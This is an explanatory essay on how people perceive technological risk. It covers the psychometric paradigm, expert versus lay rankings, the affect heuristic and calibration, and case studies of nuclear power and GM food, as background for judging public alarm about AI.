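# Why public alarm about AI risk does or does not track expert risk assessments

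## How do people judge the danger of a technology?

Risk perception is people's judgment of how dangerous something is. Psychologists began studying it in the 1970s, when the public persistently opposed nuclear power for reasons many engineers thought baseless. They found that laypeople and specialists ranked the dangers of technologies differently. Artificial intelligence now raises the same questions of whether public alarm tracks specialist opinion and whether that opinion is a good enough standard to judge it by. The answers depend partly on what people mean when they call a technology risky, because they are often considering more than how many people it might kill.

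A *risk assessment* is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, based on accident records, engineering models or expert judgment. *Perceived risk* is how risky a person judges something to be, usually on a rating scale. *Alarm* is broader and includes worry, the feeling that a problem is serious and the wish for restraint, as surveys measure them. People can worry a great deal about an event they think very unlikely, or want a technology for its benefits even though they expect it to do harm.

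### Risk as a number

Engineers and insurers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an activity can cause several kinds of harm, they add up the results. A one-in-ten chance per year of an accident that kills one person comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so does a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand. By this definition the two are equally risky, but many people would disagree.

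The unit used to express a risk changes how dangerous it seems, even when nobody disputes the arithmetic. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of seat belts. A fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million car trips, so leaving the belt off for one drive can seem reasonable. Over fifty years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chance of dying on the road is about 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33 percent.

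In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer a society's safety standards from its behaviour. He assumed that people had found an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies by trial and error, so he could use accident statistics to estimate the risks they tolerated. He then compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefits. People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as hunting or skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as the electricity supply. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

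Starr's conclusions depend largely on his premise that people approve of the risks they tolerate. People may also tolerate a risk because they don't know about it, have no say in it, or lack an affordable alternative. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen (1975) named two ways to find out which risks a society accepts: analysing recorded statistics, as Starr did, or surveying people with psychometric techniques. A group of psychologists in Oregon used surveys.

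### The psychometric paradigm

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, in 1978. Their 76 participants came from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

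Participants assessed thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each. They ranked the items, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. The others judged benefits the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

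Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales, which were the method's distinctive feature. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, and whether a person can avoid harm through skill or diligence. They also covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, whether people have learned to think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

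The analysis starts by averaging. For each hazard the researchers take the mean rating on each scale, which leaves a table of thirty rows and nine columns, and they correlate the columns with one another. In the 2013 data the involuntary risks tended also to be the uncontrollable ones (a correlation of 0.80, leaving aside the direction of the scales), and the dreaded risks tended to be the lethal ones (0.75). With this much overlap, nine scales hold far less than nine scales' worth of information. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would reproduce the correlations. With two dimensions the model is

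z_j = a_j1 F_1 + a_j2 F_2 + e_j

where z_j is a hazard's standardised score on scale j, F_1 and F_2 are its positions on the two dimensions, and e_j is whatever the dimensions leave unexplained. The weights a, or loadings, are the correlations between the scale and each dimension. Their squares add up to the share of the scale's variance that the dimensions capture. Gut-level dread in the 2013 data had loadings of −0.20 and 0.90, so the two dimensions capture 0.04 + 0.81, or 85 percent, of the differences between hazards on that scale. Across all nine scales they captured 80 percent in 1978 and 84 percent in 2013.

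In the *psychometric paradigm*, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. They typically find two. *Dread* combines horror, lack of control, catastrophic potential and unfair or involuntary exposure. *Unfamiliarity*, which most of the literature calls unknown risk, combines newness, delayed or unobservable effects and poor scientific understanding.

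The two dimensions overlapped more at first than their names suggest. In 1978 the gut-dread scale loaded almost equally on both (0.67 and 0.60), and voluntariness loaded only on unfamiliarity. Studies in the 1980s, which used other hazards and more scales, separated the dimensions more clearly, and the 2013 results look more like those. The labels are researchers' interpretation of a pattern that shifts somewhat with the list of hazards and the people who rate them.

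### The map of hazards

The best-known map of perceived risk, in Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), uses ratings on 18 qualities to place 81 hazards by dread, from left to right, and unfamiliarity, from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste are at the upper right because people dread them and find them unfamiliar. Gene technology also ranks high on unfamiliarity. Handguns, dynamite and nuclear war are at the lower right because people dread them but believe they understand them. Microwave ovens, saccharin and caffeine are at the upper left because their effects seem obscure but they frighten few people. Bicycles, swimming pools, power mowers and alcohol are at the lower left.

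Slovic reported that dread mattered most in laypeople's judgments of risk. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier they judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Many later accounts treat unfamiliarity as a second source of fear, but the evidence for that is weaker. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, perceived risk rose by about 4.4 points for each unit of dread but fell by about 4.5 for each unit of unfamiliarity. Participants rated handguns, smoking and fire fighting among the riskiest items, though all three are familiar. Nuclear power came second for perceived risk even though it had dropped to tenth of thirty on unfamiliarity.

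The list explains part of this, because it dates from the 1970s and by 2013 participants thought that science understood the risks of nearly everything on it. Newness did go with higher perceived risk after statistical control for the other eight scales, but so did better knowledge among those exposed. Unfamiliarity therefore combines qualities that can have opposite effects on perceived risk, and the distinction between them matters for a technology as recent as AI.

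The replication also found a weaker link between how risky people judged a hazard to be and how much they wanted its risk reduced. In 1978 the correlation was 0.66 among participants who had rated risks and 0.75 among those who had rated benefits. In the replication the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, neither of them statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet the average participant thought their current level of risk was about right. Motor vehicles scored 50, and participants who had rated risks wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. At least in these small samples, perceived risk is therefore a poor guide to how much people want a hazard regulated.

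Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, has been the paradigm's most persistent critic. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) and other papers, he objected to its use of ratings averaged over all participants. Averaging removes the differences between people, and a model fitted to only a few dozen means will appear to fit very well. When Sjöberg applied the standard dimensions to individual ratings, they accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in perceived risk. He also thought the dread dimension was misnamed, because it combines one question about emotion with several about how bad the consequences would be, and people can be expected to call a hazard risky if they think it will kill many. Adding whether people see a technology as tampering with nature improved the prediction.

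Some of the replication's figures support him. Participants agreed only moderately about which hazards were riskier, scoring 0.37 on a concordance scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for the more uniform group of 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averaging probably makes people's judgments look more consistent than they are. When they entered all nine scales into one regression, neither the gut-dread scale nor the severity scale independently predicted perceived risk. That last result deserves some caution, because nine overlapping predictors and thirty hazards give unstable estimates.

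Defenders of the paradigm reply that the original studies set out to compare hazards, and that Sjöberg's analysis addresses a different question. Average ratings can explain why a population finds nuclear power more worrying than bicycles, but they explain little about why one person worries more than another. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, kept individual ratings in their analysis and found a similar structure, along with real differences between people. The defenders' reply seems right as far as it goes, but it is also a large concession, because disputes about AI are mostly between people judging the same technology, and the two dimensions explain those differences least well.

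### When experts and laypeople rank the same hazards

The claim that experts see risk differently from lay people rests surprisingly heavily on one study. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) gave the thirty-item task to three lay groups from Eugene, Oregon: 40 League of Women Voters members and spouses, 30 college students, and 25 members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people. A fourth group was made up of 15 people from around the United States whose work involved risk assessment. The rankings below, where 1 is the riskiest of the thirty, cover some of the items on which the groups differed most, along with motor vehicles, on which they differed less.

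| Activity or technology | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth, and its members thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other lay groups did.

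The researchers then compared the ratings with the best technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the thirty items. The experts' ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring the correlations shows that the experts' ratings shared about 85 percent of their variance with the death estimates, while the laypeople's shared between 25 and 38 percent. The experts seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths.

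One explanation, which has some support, is that laypeople do not know how many people die from each cause. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated the frequency of 41 causes of death. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed as many as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. These errors fit the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event frequent when examples come easily to mind. Two American newspapers had much the same bias in the deaths they reported, though the correlation does not show whether the papers shaped their readers' beliefs or reflected them.

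League members and students, however, ranked nuclear power the riskiest item even though they gave it the lowest number of deaths for an average year, so ignorance of death tolls does not explain their ranking. They feared an exceptionally bad year. When the researchers asked how much worse a disastrous year would be, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. Official risk analysts of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths and thought it extremely improbable. Respondents and analysts disagreed about the facts of rare, extreme accidents, for which neither had a record to consult.

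Across all the hazards, ratings of dread and lethality, combined with estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League's and students' risk ratings almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.95. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' ratings. Slovic concluded that laypeople have a richer idea of risk that includes control, fairness and catastrophe as well as expected deaths. A National Academies guide to risk controversies similarly calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived, on the view that laypeople and experts are solving different problems. If so, the gap between first place and twentieth exists partly because the two groups mean different things by "risk". However, the instructions asked about the risk of dying, which somewhat complicates this interpretation.

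In *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002), Sjöberg called the finding that experts judge risk differently from the public an urban legend, because he thought a sample of fifteen experts gave it very little support. The fifteen included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and nobody could be a specialist in all thirty hazards, which ranged from skiing to antibiotics. In Sjöberg's own research, nuclear waste specialists rated nuclear risks lower than the public did, but much the same qualities of the hazard predicted both groups' ratings. This evidence suggests that experts differ from the public in how much risk they perceive, and far less in how they judge it.

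In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright examined the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from laypeople, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the laypeople in social and demographic traits that are associated with lower risk ratings regardless of training, so the studies could not isolate the effect of knowledge.

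Two studies offer replies to both critiques, but they support only part of the original claim. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, had already compared a larger group of experts with the public on the experts' own subject. Toxicologists thought in terms of dose, whereas many laypeople treated any exposure to a dangerous chemical as harmful. This is a substantive difference that could plausibly result from training. The survey also found that toxicologists in industry saw lower risks than those in universities, which training does not explain. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, asked insurance underwriters and students to estimate how often various events kill people. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but both groups overestimated the likelihood of dying from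 the events.

The ranking of the thirty hazards shows that one small panel of professionals used the word "risk" to mean something close to annual deaths, and that three local groups did not. It is weak evidence that experts in general judge dangers more accurately. Any comparison of expert and public views on AI raises the same doubts about who counts as an expert, whether the groups differ in age, sex or employer, and whether they understood the question the same way.

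### The affect heuristic

The psychometric studies recorded dread as one rating among others, but later work gave feeling a larger role. In real activities, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, since people have little reason to keep doing what is both dangerous and useless. In people's judgments, the two often move in opposite directions, so someone who considers a technology very beneficial also tends to consider it fairly safe. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, traced this pattern to a person's overall attitude. People who viewed an activity favourably rated its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

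The *affect heuristic* is judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling, so that a technology people like seems both safer and more useful. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested it in two ways in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They had some participants rate hazards under time pressure, reasoning that people in a hurry rely more on feeling, and found a stronger inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They also gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that its benefits were high tended to judge it less risky, and people who read that its risk was low tended to judge it more beneficial, although they had read nothing about the other side.

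The second result could partly reflect ordinary inference. A reader who learns that engineers have made a technology very safe might reasonably suppose that competent people run it and that it works well. The time-pressure result is harder to explain this way, because the participants who had less time to reason showed the stronger link.

Psychometric studies in 1978 and 2013 found no significant relationship between the average perceived risk of thirty items and their average perceived benefit. This seems to contradict the argument so far, but in those studies one group rated risks and another rated benefits, and each was told to ignore the other question, so no participant's feeling about handguns or vaccines could influence both ratings. When a survey asks the same person both questions, a respondent who says that AI is dangerous and of little use may hold two separate beliefs, or one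 feeling about AI may have shaped both answers.

### Probability neglect and calibration

Strong feeling can also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave that name to the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to its odds. A supporter of nuclear power quoted by Slovic and colleagues similarly complained that laymen discussing what might happen "sometimes don't even bother to include the 'might'". *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) demonstrated the tendency with hypothetical choices. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the harm was a painful electric shock, the amount rose only from $7 to $10.

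When people are asked outright for a probability, their answers depend heavily on how the question is put. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000.

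*Calibration* measures how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred statements a 70 percent chance of being true, about seventy will be true. People who know little can still be well calibrated if their confidence is suitably modest. In public debate, where most participants never state a probability, calibration more loosely means concern in proportion to the evidence.

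People who are very sure which of two dangers kills more people are wrong more often than they expect. In studies of lethal events, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Their confidence was about justified at odds of up to 3 to 1. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, 73 percent of their answers were correct, although 99 percent should have been. At odds of a million to one or more, 90 percent were correct. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration helped a second group only a little.

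Experts show the same fault when they go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, that would happen about once in 128 tries. In another study, experimenters showed professional mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several major branches removed. Based on the estimates of mechanics who saw the full diagram, the missing causes should have raised the category "all other problems" to 44 percent of failures. The mechanics who saw the shortened diagram put it at about 22 percent, although they had an average of 15 years of experience.

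## Did public alarm depart from expert assessment on nuclear power and biotechnology?

Comparisons between expert and public opinion are most informative for technologies with a long record, because experts are least reliable where they have little data. The two standard examples are nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly. The public was more alarmed about both than most scientists were. The size of the gap depends on the question pollsters asked, and its causes seem to differ between the two.

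### The safety record of nuclear power

Researchers usually compare energy sources by the deaths they cause per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives rates of about 25 deaths for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear power and 0.02 for solar. The figures include deaths from accidents and air pollution but not from climate change. At these rates, a town of that size would have about 25 early deaths a year if it ran entirely on coal, compared with one about every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power.

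The nuclear figure comes from dividing 2,747 deaths by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl accounts for 433 of those deaths and the 2011 accident at Fukushima for 2,314, where the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. The Chernobyl number is the easiest to dispute because it leaves out most of the cancer deaths that some researchers project among people who received small doses. The higher projections run to tens of thousands. Even so, 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, well below the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal. The coal figure is probably too low, since it assumes European pollution controls and uses research from 2007. Our World in Data thinks the global rate for coal could be four to nine times higher.

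Hydropower shows how much one disaster can change an average death rate like this. The failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people and accounts for nearly all of hydropower's deaths since 1965. Without it, hydropower's rate would be 0.04, the same as wind's. Decades without a comparable nuclear disaster are strong evidence about ordinary years but weaker evidence about the worst possible year, which is what the League members and students in *Rating the Risks* feared.

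### Three Mile Island

The most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power began on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The main pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped as steam while the operators, who thought the system had plenty, cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted as a result.

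The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees American reactors, found that the Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effects on physical health. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. About 140,000 people fled their homes, and many of those living nearby suffered acute but short-lived distress.

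*Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, reviews more than forty polls conducted between April 1979 and January 1980. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the Three Mile Island accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. Their lead recovered to 19 points in August, but opponents outnumbered them twice in the autumn. In January, supporters led by 12 points.

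Americans' opinions about the safety of nuclear plants barely changed after the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 64 percent called the plants very safe or somewhat safe, and 67 percent did in the week after the accident, although the share choosing "very safe" fell by 5 points. Support for building new plants briefly lost its lead over opposition, but not many more people said that existing plants were unsafe. Opposition to new plants also depended heavily on question wording, varying by 40 points across twelve questions that paired new plants with more or less reassuring statements about safety.

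The public reaction to the March 1979 accident looks excessive if judged by injuries alone. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain similar cases, in which events that technical experts consider minor cause strong public concern. But the accident was also evidence about how far to trust the people who had said it would not happen. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at the time, recalls in Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them* that "they really believed that major accidents were essentially impossible". Investigators did not discover that half the fuel had melted until they opened the reactor five years later. People who came to think serious accidents more likely were responding to real information, though they may have overreacted to it.

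The accident also led the NRC to change operator training, emergency planning and plant design, and to expand its resident inspector programme so that every plant had at least two. The NRC says these changes made American reactors much safer. The later safety record is therefore weaker evidence that people worried too much in 1979, because it partly reflects reforms that followed an accident people took seriously.

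The public began turning against nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cites polls in which 58 percent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971 and only 28 percent in 1980. Most of that drop came before the accident. In October 1978, a Harris poll found 56 percent opposed to a local plant and 35 percent in favor, and a poll that repeated the question shortly after the accident found almost the same result.

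Public fear alone did not stop construction. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. Costs were already rising fast, as Koomey notes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The number of plants built is therefore a poor measure of public alarm.

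### What happens when the name is hidden

Polls cannot easily separate opposition to nuclear power's recorded dangers from opposition to everything else people associate with the word "nuclear". *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate the two in an experiment on 1,226 Americans. Participants chose a mix of energy sources that would cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions. All of them saw information about the risks of each source, but only half saw the names of the technologies.

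Participants who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity mix that was 6.6 percentage points smaller than those who did not. The researchers calculate that dread leads people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. Together, these figures imply shares of about 10 percent with the name and 16 or 17 percent without it, so even the people who judged nuclear power by its numbers gave it a modest share.

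The researchers partly anticipated the objection that ordinary statistics leave out catastrophe, so the name may have reminded people of a danger the numbers did not cover. Dove and Clark's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, a university news article about the study, reports that all participants saw how many people had died in the worst accident involving each technology. Fear of past disasters themselves therefore cannot explain the difference. Participants could still have expected a future accident to be worse than any so far, or distrusted the figures.

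The name also brings to mind waste, weapons and cost, which are reasons to want less nuclear power even without dread. The 6.6 points are better understood as the combined effect of everything people associate with nuclear power beyond the risk figures. Dread is probably a large part of that, but the experiment does not show how large.

### Support in 2025 and 2026

American support for nuclear power has since risen close to its record high. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that 59 percent of adults favoured building more plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* found that 61 percent supported using nuclear energy in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record.

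Polls from 2026 show the same broad picture, though results vary widely by question and pollster. The highest figure, 77 percent in favour, comes from Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026), which also offers advice on how to strengthen support. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53 percent opposed building a plant in their own area, down from 63 percent in 2001.

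A better safety record is unlikely to be the main reason for this change. Gallup has found majority opposition only once, in 2016, when gas was cheap, and suggests that inflation after 2021 may have helped support recover. When Pew asked supporters to give their main reason in their own words, 40 percent said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon and 13 percent said it was safe. People seem to have become more interested in the benefits while still fearing the risks.

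The campaign group ecoAmerica has asked Americans since 2018 whether they support nuclear power and whether they worry about its effects on health and safety. *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that 58 percent of adults supported nuclear power, up 9 points from 2018, while 73 percent were still concerned about health and safety, down 7 points. At least three in ten adults therefore supported nuclear power and were also concerned about health and safety.

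More Americans now oppose a local AI data centre (71 percent) than a local nuclear plant (53 percent), according to the survey in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opponents of the data centres mostly mentioned water, electricity, pollution and the quality of local life, and fewer mentioned AI itself. Local opposition to a technology's buildings, like the number of cancelled reactors, is therefore not a direct measure of how dangerous people think the technology is.

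### Genetically modified food

The gap over GM food was much wider. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of American adults and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society. Its report *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* (2015) includes the following results, in percent. The figure for adults on climate change is from a 2013 survey.

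| View | AAAS scientists | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88 | 37 |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68 | 28 |
| The country should build more nuclear plants | 65 | 45 |
| The country should use more fracking | 31 | 39 |
| The country should allow more offshore drilling | 32 | 52 |
| Population growth will be a major problem | 82 | 59 |
| Climate change is a very serious problem | 77 | 33 |

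The public was more alarmed than scientists about GM food, pesticides and nuclear power, but less alarmed about climate change, population growth and drilling, so laypeople do not simply worry more about everything. The 51-point gap on GM food concerns whether it is safe to eat, a factual question on which specialists can gather evidence. The 20-point gap on nuclear power is harder to read as a disagreement about risk, because two people who agree about every risk may still disagree about whether to build more reactors. The scientists were also AAAS members, who work in all the sciences, and most of them are not specialists in crop genetics or reactor safety.

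Specialists who reviewed the evidence on GM food reached much the same view as the AAAS majority. A US National Academies committee reviewed hundreds of studies for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. It compared long-term trends in cancer and other diseases in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they ate little of it, and found no pattern suggesting that GM food had contributed to disease. However, weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides used with some GM crops, and the committee considered this a major agricultural problem.

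Most of an apparent improvement in public attitudes to GM food between two Pew surveys could come from a change in the question's wording. In 2014, 57 percent called GM food unsafe, while in a later survey 39 percent thought it worse for health than other food. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016), from a website sympathetic to biotechnology, describes this as a sharp improvement. But the later survey asked people to compare GM food with non-GM food and let them call the two equally healthy.

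Lack of education explains only part of the original gap. Among adults with a college degree, 49 percent considered GM food safe, 12 points more than the public as a whole but 39 points fewer than the scientists. A more promising explanation is that people misjudged how well scientists understood GM food. Sixty-seven percent of adults thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Anyone who believes that has some reason to be cautious, and their mistake is about what scientists know.

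Lucia Savadori and colleagues (2004), in *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology*, asked experts and members of the public to rate several uses of biotechnology in food and medicine. The public rated every use as riskier than the experts did and thought the technology less useful, but both groups considered the food uses riskier than the medical ones. For food, potential harm and potential benefits predicted both groups' risk ratings, while familiarity and scientific knowledge of the risk predicted only the public's. As with Sjöberg's nuclear specialists, the two groups seem to have differed more in how much risk they perceived than in how they judged it.

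Some opponents of genetically modified food may not be weighing risks and benefits at all. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans who matched the population in gender, age and income. Of these, 64 percent opposed genetic modification, and 71 percent of the opponents, or 45 percent of the whole sample, thought it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. These absolute opponents felt more disgust at the idea of eating GM food than other respondents did. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for people's own assessments of risk and benefit.

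If that is right, many people who tell a pollster that GM food is unsafe are expressing a moral objection, and more safety studies will not change their minds. But people can agree with an absolute statement in a survey without acting on it. In Pew's survey, only a quarter of adults said they always checked whether the food they bought was genetically modified, and only 35 percent of those who thought it unsafe said so. Checking was harder because shops did not have to label GM food at the time, but people who thought the food morally intolerable would probably have made more effort. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) also disputed the role of disgust. They found no link between disgust and opposition when they used what they considered a proper measure of disgust.

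In *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of US adults. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the worse they did on a test of science and genetics and the better they thought they understood GM food. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

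This striking failure of calibration among the most extreme opponents doesn't explain why a majority of Americans, most of whom were less opposed, called GM food unsafe. The test also covered general science, so it did not measure what people knew about the risks of particular crops. Together, the studies suggest that moral discomfort, a low opinion of the benefits and a mistaken belief that scientists were still unsure all contributed to the gap between public and expert views of GM food. Nobody has shown convincingly how much each contributed.

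### Was the public simply wrong?

People can have reasons to worry about a technology besides deaths and illness. Many scientists and commentators overlook these reasons when they conclude from these two cases that the public feared safe technologies because it did not know the facts. Spent reactor fuel has killed hardly anyone, so it adds almost nothing to nuclear power's deaths per terawatt-hour, but it will stay dangerous for thousands of years, and the United States still has no permanent place to put it. In a YouGov poll described in World Nuclear News' *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal* (2026), more than 80 percent of Americans wanted a permanent solution to be a national priority.

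Accident statistics also leave out the spread of nuclear weapons. India obtained sensitive weapons technology soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. According to a history published by Brookings (2016), this strengthened the resolve of people who saw nuclear power and nuclear weapons as directly related. The industry replied that no state had ever built a weapon by diverting material from a commercial plant. That was accurate, but it excluded research reactors, and India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in one that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

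People could accept everything the National Academies found about the health effects of GM food and still object to seed companies' power over farmers or to their own lack of choice as shoppers. The companies patented their crops and had farmers sign contracts that barred them from saving seed for the next year. American shoppers often could not tell which products contained GM ingredients, and Congress did not require disclosure until 2016.

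These concerns were real, but they do not justify everything the public believed. When Pew asked opponents of nuclear power for their main reason in 2025, 44 percent mentioned safety and only 14 percent mentioned toxic waste. The 57 percent of adults who called GM food unsafe to eat were answering a question about health, and the evidence contradicted their answer.

The public also failed to apply the same standards to the alternatives. In the polls after Three Mile Island, large majorities preferred coal to nuclear power, and in one survey only 25 percent chose nuclear. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity. People downwind of a coal plant don't choose to breathe its smoke, so someone who opposes reactors because of involuntary exposure should oppose coal plants more strongly.

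David Ropeik, who writes about risk perception, argues that fear of nuclear power is not "right or wrong" but a product of how the brain works (quoted in *"How Our Brains Work" in Perceptions of Nuclear Power*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). That may be true of the feeling, but a decision to burn coal instead of uranium can be judged partly by the deaths it causes. By that measure, the public of 1979 badly misjudged the relative risks of coal and nuclear power, even though several of its reasons for disliking nuclear power were sound.

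### What made these gaps measurable

People who say the public worried too much about reactors or GM food can cite an operating record. Reactors had generated nearly 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, and North Americans had eaten GM food for about twenty years when the National Academies reviewed it. In 1979 the nuclear record was much shorter. AI has a growing record of everyday harms such as errors and fraud, but no record of the catastrophes that cause some of the greatest alarm. One catastrophe can greatly change an assessment, as hydropower's record before and after the Banqiao dam failure shows.

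The experts also broadly agreed, at least about the facts: 88 percent of scientists considered GM food safe to eat. They were more divided on the policy question of building more reactors, which a third of the same scientists opposed, and specialists disagree even more about the gravest risks from AI. When experts are divided, the public can appear more or less alarmed than the average expert even though many experts share the public's view.

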